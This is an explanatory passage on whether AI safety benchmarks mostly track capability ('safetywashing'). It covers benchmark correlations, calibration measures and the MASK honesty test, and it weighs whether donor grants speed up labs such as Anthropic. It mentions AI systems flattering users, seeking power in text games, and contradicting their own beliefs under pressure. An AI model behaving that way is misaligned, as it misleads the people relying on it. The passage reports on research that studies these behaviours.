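| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
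| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

The first four safety tests correlated with capability more strongly than the general tests did with each other, which was about 0.68 on average. A company could raise these safety scores by training a larger model and then announce progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. On the last two tests, more capable models tended to do worse.

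The result can depend on the choice of measure. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One common measure of calibration had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, and another had a correlation of only 0.20. The first measure also rewards a model for getting more answers right.

These correlations don't show that safety research made AI more capable, because they compare finished models and don't test what any particular technique added. The models are also old, and two of the tests that tracked capability could still measure something people want, since a model that recognises moral considerations may cause fewer accidents. The results do suggest that donors needn't pay for improvements that come with scale anyway. Some of the same researchers followed up in 2025 with MASK, a test that separates honesty from accuracy by checking whether a model under pressure will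 contradict what it otherwise states as true. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

The same ambiguity affects what companies say now. According to Nolan, executives at OpenAI and Anthropic argue that safety and capability don't conflict, because more powerful models usually follow their users' intentions better. But the consequences can be more severe when these models do go wrong, so they can be more dangerous even if they behave better on average.

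The acceleration argument applies better to the founding of these companies than to most grants today. The whole 2021 round that Tallinn led equaled about 1.4% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, so donors' capital no longer makes much difference to the company's speed. Grants can still speed it up by paying for research that improves its products or by training people it later hires.
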